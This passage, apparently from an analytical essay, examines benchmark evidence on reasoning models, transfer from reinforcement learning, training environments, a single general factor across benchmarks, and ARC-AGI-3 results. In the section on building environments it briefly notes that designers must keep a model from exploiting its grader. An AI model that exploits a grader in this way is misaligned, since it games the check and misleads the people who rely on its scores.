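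### Where o1 improved

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its main general model at the time. AIME is a contest for strong American high-school students, and GPQA Diamond is part of the GPQA science test. Since the tests left different amounts of room for improvement, the last column shows how much the error rate fell.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Fall in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 60.3 | 94.8 | 87% |
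| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5 | 92.8 | 82% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 74.4 | 72% |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2 | 64.7 | 41% |
| MMMU: college questions with images | 69.1 | 78.2 | 29% |
| MathVista: mathematics with images | 63.8 | 73.9 | 28% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6 | 69.2 | 20% |

The largest gains came in mathematics and physics, where a long calculation can determine the answer. Biology gained least, but that result is very uncertain because only 19 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions are on biology. In Codeforces programming contests, o1 ranked above 89% of human competitors and GPT-4o above 11%.

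The improvement was still broad. On MMLU, o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of 57 subjects, though its overall score was only about 3 or 4 points higher than GPT-4o's 88.0. (OpenAI's release lists 90.8 for o1 and 92.3 for the preview version. *simple-evals*, a public set of tests and results that OpenAI maintained until 2025, lists 91.8 for o1 and 90.8 for the preview, so OpenAI probably swapped the two in the release.) People who compared answers to open-ended requests clearly preferred the preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks.

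These results do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI hasn't said whether the two models share the same pretraining, and it tested o1 at the maximum setting for reasoning time. Extra computation at test time, at least in its simplest form, was not enough by itself to bring GPT-4o up to o1's level. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each AIME problem raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3 to 13.4.

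OpenAI then trained a version of o1 further on programming for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Its Codeforces rating rose from 1,673 to 1,807, and it placed at the 49th percentile in the olympiad under the contest's rules.

### GPT-4.5 and the reasoning models

OpenAI released GPT‑4.5 in February 2025. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) calls it the company's largest model for chat and attributes its progress mainly to the older method of using more computation and data in unsupervised learning, or pretraining. It does not reason at length before answering. Two months later, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* listed GPT‑4.5's scores beside those of the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. The table below takes its figures from that list, except for the SimpleQA results, which come from *simple-evals*.

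| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.1 | 36.7 | 74.3 | 87.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 46.0 | 69.5 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 33.2 | 38.0 | 41.0 | 49.3 |
| SWE-Lancer: freelance programming jobs, share of pay earned | 32.6 | 37.3 | 32.1 | 18.0 |
| MMLU | 85.7 | 90.8 | 91.8 | 86.9 |
| MMLU in other languages | 81.4 | 85.1 | 87.7 | 80.7 |
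| SimpleQA: short factual questions | 38.8 | 62.5 | 42.6 | 13.8 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every benchmark in the table, as expected from the earlier record of larger models. The reasoning models scored much higher in mathematics, but their results were less even across benchmarks. o3-mini had the highest mathematics score of the four models but scored below GPT-4o on SWE-Lancer, multilingual MMLU and SimpleQA. Across the four models, AIME scores correlate with GPQA scores at 0.90 and with SimpleQA scores at −0.57.

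A plausible reading is that pretraining a larger model on more text adds facts, while reinforcement learning improves how a model uses what it already knows. The small models' scores fit this reading. On a version of MATH, o1-mini scored 90.0 and GPT-4o mini 70.2, but on SimpleQA o1-mini scored lower, 7.6 against 9.5.

The comparison is only suggestive. OpenAI has not published the size, training data or compute of any of these models, and o3-mini is presumably small, which would by itself explain its poor recall of facts. GPT-4.5 also had new post-training, some of it on data from smaller models. The reasoning models used more computation per answer. Even a single model's scores depend on the test set-up. For o3-mini on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported 61.0 in February 2025, its best internal result, but 49.3 in April. GPT-4o's score on GPQA rises from 46.0 to about 54 if a language model,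 rather than a simple text pattern, extracts its answers.

### Why GPT-5 took less compute

GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). That is nearly twice GPT-4.5's score, yet GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 did. Each earlier whole-numbered generation had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before.

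Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to how little compute developers had been using for post-training. Most had used about a hundred times as much for pretraining. Once the new reasoning methods appeared, tripling the small amount of post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling the huge amount of pretraining compute. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that the methods let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold for the same performance, though the factor varies with the benchmark. For example, a developer that spent $2 million on post-training either way could use the methods to match the performance of a model that cost $200 million to pretrain with one that cost $20 million.

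Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did not apply the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time, the compute for experiments and enough good post-training data, and was under pressure from competitors to release something. The estimate covers only the final training run. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

This kind of saving can't last. If pretraining costs $20 million and post-training costs $2 million, tripling post-training raises the total by 18%. Once post-training also costs $20 million, tripling it doubles the total. Epoch AI therefore expected the next generation to use more compute than GPT-4.5, unless a shortage of good text or reinforcement learning tasks prevented it.

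### How much a model can learn from a reward

The philosopher Toby Ord believes that the change of method also makes a benchmark score weaker evidence of other abilities. His essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) starts by counting bits of information. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Late in pretraining, the model can already predict much of the text, so it gains about 3 bits from each token it processes.

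In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model writes its whole attempt before it learns anything. If it succeeds with probability p, the result carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit when p is one half, 0.47 when p is 0.9 and 0.08 when p is 0.99. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a typical length for attempts by models of o1's generation, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. For long tasks in which the model works as an agent, taking many steps with software tools, he guesses a million tokens per attempt. The information per token is then about a millionth of what pretraining offers.

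Reinforcement learning has nevertheless worked very well, and Ord's explanation is that the loss makes the resulting skills narrower. He points to DeepMind's game-playing agents, which reached superhuman skill by reinforcement learning but learned little from one game that helped with another. Pretraining taught models about thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, so better scores on one topic went with gains on untested ones. The gains from reinforcement learning are largest on the topics that developers selected. Ord hypothesizes that high scores on targeted benchmarks will become less and less informative about performance on everything else.

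He raises several objections himself. The figures are upper limits, and a model may absorb far less than pretraining offers. Much of what it absorbs is worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, whereas success at a task nearly always matters. Developers can also give partial credit. If a task has ten separate requirements and the reward is the share that the model meets, the reward has 11 possible values and can carry up to 3.5 bits, which helps but is still far too little to close a million-fold gap.

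OpenAI's quiet retirement of GPT-4.5, which Ord notes, is poor evidence that pretraining had stopped working. OpenAI said it retired the model because GPT-4.1 offered similar or better performance on many tasks at much lower cost, and according to Epoch AI, post-training gave a better return on spending. The game-playing agents had no pretraining to build on, whereas a language model already has broad knowledge, so a few bits that teach it to check its work could be useful in many fields. We can test for this by training a model on one subject and evaluating it on others, but not by counting bits.

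### Training on mathematics, testing elsewhere

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 public reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not transferred their gains to other fields. Models trained by reinforcement learning transferred their gains much more consistently than models fine-tuned on worked solutions. Because the models differed in many other ways, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment.

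Researchers trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's solutions, using only those that reached the right answer. Another wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the answer was correct.

| Test | Base | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
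| GPQA Diamond: science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench: programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench: planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA: medical exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA: questions about documents | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO: common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval: following exact instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval: recognising invented facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

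After reinforcement learning on only mathematics, the model improved on all eight other tests. This is direct evidence of transfer and counts against the strongest version of Ord's hypothesis. Training by imitation improved mathematics scores almost as much but lowered scores on six of the eight other tests.

The size of the transfer is harder to judge. Both methods raised the planning score by more than 50 points, which suggests that the base model had often failed to give its answers in a usable form. CoQA's starting score of 10.0 may be low for the same reason. Such gains could disappear if every model were prepared the same way. Reinforcement learning raised the average of the other three reasoning tests (science, programming and medicine) from 36.6 to 46.2. Scores rose by only 2.6 points on medical exams, which depend heavily on knowledge, and by 0.8 on following instructions.

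Huan and colleagues also measured how far each method moved the model's next-token probabilities from those of the base model. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. On IFEval, the divergence was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after imitation of short solutions without extended reasoning. When the researchers asked for a resignation email, reinforcement learning had changed the ranking of 14 tokens in the reply, while imitation of long solutions had changed 158, including many cases of "Wait" and "Hmm". When a model learns few bits per attempt, training may also disturb less of what it learned in pretraining, so the inefficiency that worries Ord might help preserve breadth even if it adds little.

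Cheng and colleagues found a sharper limit on how far training in one domain helps in others. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one of six domains at a time, then tested each model on all six. Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose even when the training problems came from another domain, but scores in logic, simulation and table reading rose meaningfully only when the model had trained on that domain. The pattern was much the same at both sizes.

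Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that Qwen's pretraining had covered mathematics, programming and science heavily, so almost any reasoning practice could bring out those skills, whereas skills in the other three domains had to be learned. The three domains that benefited may also have more in common. Answer format is a less likely explanation here than in the experiment with Qwen3-14B, because they kept training until scores levelled off and the larger model was already good at following instructions. They selected the version of each model with the best average over 13 tests, which should have favoured transfer, so the lack of it in three domains is more convincing.

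They also found that keeping only difficult problems improved results within a domain but harmed transfer to other domains. Making training more efficient for one target can therefore make the gains narrower.

In both experiments, training on mathematics helped with programming and science. Neither experiment shows how far the benefit extends to tasks that pretraining covered thinly, which are the tasks where informative benchmark scores would be most useful.

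### From office work to software

*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, August 2026) looked for transfer between kinds of work that have less in common. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a public model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 office tasks. The tasks involved documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, and none involved software engineering. A successful attempt usually took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use and 80,000 to 100,000 tokens.

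In training, the model first imitated 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, because it rarely got far enough on its own to earn a reward. It then made eight attempts at each task, and the reward for each attempt was the share of requirements it met.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks kept out of training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon: long tasks with many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
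| BFCL-V4: calling software functions | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: changes to real software | 20.5% | 26.3% |

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks, so the rise of 5.8 points is a net gain of about 42 tasks. The trained model solved 77 tasks that the original had failed, so it must have failed about 35 that the original had solved. That difference is too large to explain by luck in the choice of tasks, but the result comes from one training run, and a second might have turned out differently.

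After training, the model also ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%, and its changes added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. In one task, both versions had to convert a component of a chat program. The original stopped after checking that the new functions existed, leaving other code that still called the old ones. The trained version searched for those calls and updated them. Ritchie and colleagues think that long tasks teach a model to set sensible subgoals, keep track of its findings and the original requirements, and verify its work.

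That would be a good example of a general skill, but the experiment can't rule out other explanations. Kimi K2.6 may have picked up careful habits from its own training on code, and the Qwen model could have copied them during the first stage. The experiment didn't include a model that went through only the imitation stage, or one trained on an equal amount of software engineering. The researchers also work for Surge AI, which sells training data and has an interest in the conclusion. They acknowledge that the causal explanation is still a hypothesis.

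### Making environments

The office tasks are an example of what developers call a training environment, which contains a task, a starting state such as a set of files and accounts, tools the model can use, and a grader that checks the final state. In the office collection, each grader is a program that tests several requirements. For a student timetable, one requirement might be that every chosen course is at second-year level.

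Environments became a product in 2025. In September, TechCrunch, citing The Information, reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Surge AI and younger companies such as Mechanize build environments for particular kinds of work, and AI developers also have their own teams building them.

Researchers can also generate environments automatically, starting from a benchmark. Kang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, describe a system that does this in four steps:

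1. The model attempts tasks from the target benchmark, and another language model compares its successes with its failures to find missing skills, such as looking up the right customer record.
2. For each missing skill, a language model writes a new environment with the same tools and rules as the benchmark, in which success depends mainly on that skill. A random seed generates as many different tasks as needed.
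3. Reinforcement learning trains a small set of additional parameters in each environment.
4. A final stage of training combines these additions in one model.

The system selects a skill if the skill is missing at least 20 percentage points more often in failed attempts than in successful ones, and is missing in at least a tenth of all failures. One pass of this analysis takes about five minutes.

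With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method raised the score on τ²-Bench, a test of customer service, from 32.9% to 48.2%, and the score on SWE-bench Verified from 26% to 41%. With a stronger 27-billion-parameter model, it reached 73.2% on SWE-bench Verified, just above the 72.8% of OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex. Those two scores are a weak basis for comparing the models in general, because the 27-billion-parameter model was trained in environments designed around its failures on the benchmark. The same targeting suits a company that wants a customer-service agent.

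Two founders of OpenAI made similar criticisms of benchmarks in late 2025. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November that developers draw on benchmarks when they design training environments because they want good scores at release. He thought this, together with poor generalisation, could explain why models do so well on tests and still make elementary mistakes in use. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and is likely to have a less successful career than a talented student who practised for 100. Andrej Karpathy wrote in his review of the year that he had lost trust in benchmarks. A benchmark is nearly always a set of tasks with checkable results, so developers can easily build similar environments and train on them.

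Neither statement is a measurement, and both men were describing practices that outsiders can only partly see. However, Kang and colleagues' system is a public example of such targeting.

### Would enough variety restore general gains?

Some researchers expect broader training to help models, as a wider education might help Sutskever's student. Mechanize argued in a 2025 essay, *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, that reinforcement learning was at the stage language models had reached before GPT-3, when researchers still fine-tuned a model for each task. Training on thousands of varied environments might produce a model that copes with unfamiliar tasks, as pretraining on varied text had done. Mechanize sells environments, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but the argument can be judged on its merits. Across a thousand different environments, a model would earn little reward from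 a trick that works with one spreadsheet program, whereas checking its work would help in most of them.

Some evidence supports this. Ritchie and colleagues cite earlier work on instruction tuning in which generalisation depended more on the number and variety of tasks than on the number of examples of each. They also cite similar results for reinforcement learning in games with randomly generated levels. The earlier gains from choosing pretraining text to suit many benchmarks at once also fit this pattern.

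Cheng and colleagues' results support a more modest version. Their two final models, trained on all six domains together, beat the best comparable public models by an average of 7.9 and 6.7 points over 17 tests, but those tests came from the same six domains. If logic and table reading each need their own practice, a model trained on a wide range of environments may be good at everything in that range and still gain little outside it. Its average score on a broad set of benchmarks would rise whether or not it improved outside that range.

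The other difficulty is the work needed to build environments. People had already written the text used for pretraining, but someone has to design each environment and make sure that the model can't exploit its grader. Automatic generation reduces this work, but Kang and colleagues' system generates variety within one target at a time. A proper test of the argument would train one model on many different environments and another on the same number of similar ones, then compare them on kinds of work that neither had practised.

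## Whether one factor still describes models in 2025 and 2026

Models that score well on one benchmark still tend to score well on others, even if developers now train hard on chosen tasks. Epoch AI compared models' results on 15 benchmarks, each of which shared at least five models with every other, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (One passage on Epoch AI's page reverses these two figures, but the page's summary and Epoch AI's newsletter both give them in this order.) A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore typically predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as its rank on another mathematics test.

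Five models are so few that two tests ranking them at random would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. But across all the pairs, chance would produce correlations centred on zero, so it cannot explain a median of 0.73. The wide range of models is a more serious problem. METR's time horizons benchmark, which measures the length of task a model can complete, has results for models from a version of GPT-2 to Anthropic's Opus 4.5 from 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, and Epoch AI expects more disagreement between benchmarks over such a short period.

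*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* also found a single dominant factor in a factor analysis of 156 models. That factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and parallel analysis supported no others. All ten benchmarks had loadings above 0.76 on it, which implies a correlation of at least about 0.58 between any two of them.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

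Epoch AI relies on this agreement to give each model a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is its value on the index. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Two benchmarks in the index have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

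| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The formula can also estimate a model's capability from its score. A model that scores 72% on ARC-AGI should be ln(0.72/0.28)/0.21, or about 4.5 points, above the benchmark's difficulty, which puts the model's capability at 150. A model's scores on different benchmarks rarely imply exactly the same capability, so Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together.

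This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. If an old model took LAMBADA and MMLU, and a newer one took MMLU and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, their MMLU scores help place LAMBADA and FrontierMath on a common scale. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, from LAMBADA to recent tests of computer use, and gives values for 264 models.

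The index assumes a single dimension, so the evidence for that assumption has to come from how well the index reproduces the actual scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 179 models and 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number accounted for an average of 81% of the variation. They acknowledge that one number cannot fully capture a model's abilities and chose it for simplicity.

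Individual models can be far from the curve. In figures that Epoch AI published with an earlier edition of the index, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scores 105.4 on the index and solves 34% of the GSM-8K arithmetic problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder scores slightly lower on the index, at 104.2, but solves 66% of the problems. The Qwen model is more than a year newer, and the difference resembles the gaps that uneven training on school arithmetic produced in earlier comparisons.

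### What a point on the index means

The numbers on the index are partly a convention. If Epoch AI doubled every capability and difficulty and halved every slope, or added the same amount to every capability and difficulty, the formula would predict the same scores. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On Ho and colleagues' original scale, GPT-5 was at 2.65.

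Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as arbitrary but linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) disputes this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. The claim of linearity depends on the assumption that every benchmark has a logistic curve, differing only in position and slope. If we squared every value on the index and redrew the benchmark curves to match, the predicted scores would be identical, but the first rise would be 2,100 units and the second 2,900. We cannot tell from benchmark scores alone which version has the right units.

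This objection leaves the order of the models largely intact. Lewis finds that models' ranks correlate at about 0.97 with their values on the index. But the objection does undermine claims about how much better one model is than another, or whether progress has accelerated.

Lewis's second objection is that the mix of tests changes along with the models, because people build benchmarks to distinguish between current models. Many new tests from 2024 onwards cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. These newer benchmarks also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones. If hard coding tests make up more of the index, a model that is unusually good at coding will rise on it even if its other abilities stay the same. Lewis suggests that this could explain part of the apparent acceleration in 2024, but considers the evidence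 far from conclusive. In any case, the general factor summarises performance only on the kinds of test that people have chosen to build.

### Release date and the general factor

Models released later tend to do better on everything, which could by itself make benchmark scores correlate. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tried to remove this effect. On 6 July 2026, Zhu recorded data from a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, which tests every model with the same software. Zhu kept 421 configurations, each consisting of one model at one setting for how much it reasons.

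Zhu used twelve benchmarks. Eight cover scientific knowledge, coding, long documents and following instructions. The other four, which Zhu calls economic, resemble paid work: GDPval, in which judges compare models' work on professional tasks; Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work; and two tests of customer service under a company's rules. Only 96 of the configurations had scores on all twelve, and the main results apply to these.

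The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. Its eigenvalue was 9.53, compared with 1.79 for random data. The second eigenvalue, 0.91, was below the 1.57 that random data could produce, so parallel analysis again supported a single factor. Both this study and the one of 156 models used scores from Artificial Analysis, so their results aren't fully independent.

Release date accounted for about half the variance in models' positions on the leading factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu then subtracted a straight-line time trend from each benchmark's scores, much as Kearns had subtracted the effect of model size. If that trend were the only reason the benchmarks were correlated, subtracting it should leave correlations near zero.

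To measure the change, Zhu extracted three factors and calculated the first factor's share of the variance that the three explained together. This differs from the 79.4%, which is a share of all the variance in the scores. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6% after the adjustment. The 95% interval for this 14.9-point fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the share may not have fallen at all. Zhu had decided in advance to look for a fall of at least 15 points, but based that threshold on a misreading of Kearns, so it matters little that the fall narrowly missed it.

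Other versions of the analysis gave quite different results:

| Sample | First factor's share | Fall after adjusting for date |
|---|---|---|
| 96 configurations | 74.5% | 14.9 points |
| 89 models, one configuration each | 90.2% | 24.1 points |
| 58 models with known training compute | – | 16.5 points |

Keeping one configuration per model removed only seven rows but changed the share more than adjusting for date did. On the 58 models, adjusting for both date and compute lowered the share by 9.3 points, less than adjusting for date alone. The share is probably unstable because Zhu extracted three factors from data that support one, which leaves the division among them poorly determined. Parallel analysis gave a more reliable result, still supporting exactly one factor after the adjustment. Models that did well for their release date on one test tended to do so on the others.

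The adjustment doesn't separate progress in ability from the passage of time, because later models have better data and training. It also doesn't remove other common causes, since two models from the same month may differ greatly in size and in how much their developers spent on them.

### Why more factors can predict better

Zhu also tested whether a single number is enough to predict a score. For each economic benchmark, the procedure was:

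1. Set the benchmark aside and summarise each model's other eleven scores, either as one average or as three factor scores.
2. Learn the relation between that summary and the missing benchmark from four fifths of the models.
3. Predict the benchmark for the remaining fifth, and repeat until every model has a prediction.
4. Compare the squared errors of the two summaries.

With ridge regression, a linear method that discourages extreme weights, the three factors predicted the economic scores slightly better than the average did, explaining 80.8% of the variation rather than 77.1%. The mean squared error was 0.037 lower (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), where 1 is the variance of a benchmark's scores, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

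This result is compatible with the finding of a single factor, because a dimension too small for parallel analysis to distinguish from random data may still improve predictions slightly. For example, of two models with the same average, the one that does better on command-line tasks may also do better on GDPval. A plain average misses this because it gives every test equal weight, while a linear method can weight the three factors to suit the benchmark it is predicting.

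The gain does not show that economic benchmarks measure a separate ability. Three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by an average of 0.048. When Zhu set one economic benchmark aside, the other three remained among the predictors, so the experiment doesn't show whether academic tests alone would have been enough to predict it. Some of the gain may also come from weighting the tests differently rather than from further dimensions. Even if all the tests measured one ability, the best index would give more weight to the tests that measure it most accurately.

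Methods based on decision trees gave the opposite result, predicting less accurately with three factors than with the average. A decision tree sorts models by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a model's average is above some value, and predicts the typical score of the models in the same group. Mean squared error rose by 0.23 for a random forest, which averages many trees, and by 0.18 for gradient boosting, which adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors. Zhu points out that these methods fitted the economic scores worse than ridge regression even with the average, and that using three inputs with so few models worsened the fit further.

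The form of the factor scores probably contributed to the reversal. The first of the three factors explained only 11% of the variation in economic scores, so a model's general level was evidently spread across all three. A linear method can recover that level as a weighted sum of the factors. A tree splits on one factor at a time and has to approximate the sum in steps, which takes far more data than the 77 or so models available for each round of training. The reversal is therefore better evidence about the methods than about the number of abilities, but it does show that the advantage of several factors depends on assuming a linear relation.

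### A second component and its Claude models

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a second dimension in the scores behind the index. The first principal component again had positive weights on all the main benchmarks but explained only about half the variance. The second component was borderline compared with random data, and the rest looked like noise.

The second component gives high scores to models that are better at acting as agents than their general level would suggest. Its largest positive weights are on tests of office work, operating a computer and playing the factory-building game Factorio. It has negative weights on two visual tests and on the hardest FrontierMath problems. The component was jokingly named "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest scores were all Claude models from Anthropic. The five with the lowest scores were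 all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern in the errors of their one-dimensional fit. Claude models did better than predicted on the software test SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test involving images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. Both analyses draw on Epoch AI's collection of scores, so they aren't independent. But the pattern matches what Anthropic is publicly known to have focused on, which makes it more credible than a borderline statistic alone would be.

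The first component explains half the variance in Epoch AI's data and 79.4% in Zhu's, but this difference does not establish that the general factor is much weaker in Epoch AI's data, because the two datasets were built differently. Zhu used twelve benchmarks that one company had run in the same way, and only configurations with all twelve scores. Epoch AI combined benchmarks from many sources with different testing procedures, and most models had scores on only some of them. Differences in procedure add variation that is not shared across benchmarks, which lowers the percentage of variance the first component explains.

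Epoch AI filled in each missing score with a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar models that had taken the test. This could strengthen or weaken the apparent agreement, depending on which scores are missing. Epoch AI also merged a model's reasoning settings by taking its best scores, while Zhu counted settings separately. Comparing the two shares properly would require analysing the same models and benchmarks both ways. Zhu's 74.5% is even less comparable, because it leaves out the variance that the benchmarks do not share.

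### Deep and contingent readings

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant first component. The "deep" explanation is that one shared underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it raises scores on all of them. The "contingent" explanation is that models have many separate abilities, and improving each takes its own work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for all the improvements.

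Epoch AI finds precedents for both narrow and broad improvement. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else, whereas early language models improved on many tasks at once.

The two readings predict nearly the same results on familiar benchmarks, even after adjusting for release date. On the contingent reading, a developer with more money can improve coding, mathematics and office work more than a poorer competitor can in the same month. A larger budget then raises all three scores together, as model size did for history and coding in the earlier example, so the adjusted scores correlate without any shared ability.

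The deep and contingent readings imply different results on tasks that developers have neglected. If the deep reading is right, models that lead on ordinary benchmarks should also lead on an unfamiliar test, and a developer that concentrates on one field should see gains in others. If the contingent reading is right, scores on the unfamiliar test should lag until somebody trains for it, and each developer's models should be strongest in the fields where it has invested.

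The second component gives modest support to the contingent reading, because Anthropic's investment in coding and agents did not make its models equally strong at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training environments may be stronger evidence, since a developer that could improve everything at once would need them less. But training in those environments might also generalise well, so the spending doesn't settle the question. In the transfer experiments with public models, training led to gains in some untrained fields and little improvement in others.

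A developer could keep all the scores rising under either reading, but the cost would differ. Under the contingent reading, Epoch AI expects broad progress to last only as long as developers have the investment to keep working on each ability.

### Looking for an unfamiliar test

Epoch AI suggests checking more directly by finding an uncontaminated test of something unusual and seeing whether its scores follow the general factor. This is hard because outsiders haven't seen a model's training data, so they don't know what is unusual for it. Tests that the best models fail also attract more attention than tests they pass, which makes neglected weaknesses look more common than they are.

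The study of 156 models tried something of this kind with three tests adapted from neuropsychology. One uses Raven's matrices, puzzles where the model finds the missing item in a three-by-three grid of patterns. Another tests whether a model can keep track of hidden tokens, and the third tests whether it notices that a rule for sorting cards has changed. Across ten models, the combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, as the deep reading predicts.

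The picture version of Raven's matrices was an exception. Across ten models, its scores correlated at only 0.09 with the general average. The 95% interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the result is compatible with a fairly strong relation or none. Across six models, its scores correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of visual patterns. The models may also have had trouble reading the pictures. On one version of the hidden-token test, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description to the image. Trouble of this kind would lower the correlation between the puzzles and text benchmarks even if reasoning were a single ability.

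### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a larger attempt at an unfamiliar test, made up of simple turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan a sequence of moves. The games don't rely on language or outside knowledge, and the score depends on whether the player succeeds and how few actions it needs. Chollet (2026) reports that people could solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

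ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, examined 160 attempts by two leading models. Its analysis, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. In one common type of failure, a model correctly identified the immediate effect of an action but inferred incorrectly how the game worked. Models also abandoned correct hypotheses or kept wrong ones.

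In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for a new OpenAI model. This result comes from the standard harness, which is the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. It keeps only the notes that the model chooses to write. A second harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. The same model did far better with it:

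| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare developers on equal terms, so 62.7% is the score to compare with the earlier ones. The other column shows that much of the remaining shortfall came from difficulty carrying information from one move to the next. With OpenAI's features and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels.

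The scores below 1% fit the contingent reading, since models that did well on many other benchmarks failed almost completely on a new kind of task. But they also fit the deep reading, because Epoch AI's formula predicts that all models will score near zero on a test much harder than their general level, and that their scores will rise once they become good enough. The differences between scores such as 0.43% and 0.18% are too small to show whether the ranking follows the general factor.

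The rise to 62.7% is equally ambiguous. It would be good evidence for the deep reading if Astra had never practised anything similar, because a model with better general reasoning would then have mastered games that nobody had prepared it for. But the format and a set of example games had been public for months. ARC Prize keeps other games hidden and argues that this makes memorisation impossible. A developer can still build similar games and train on them, as the GPQA results showed for multiple-choice questions. ARC Prize's report doesn't describe Astra's training, so outsiders cannot tell how much Astra had practised.

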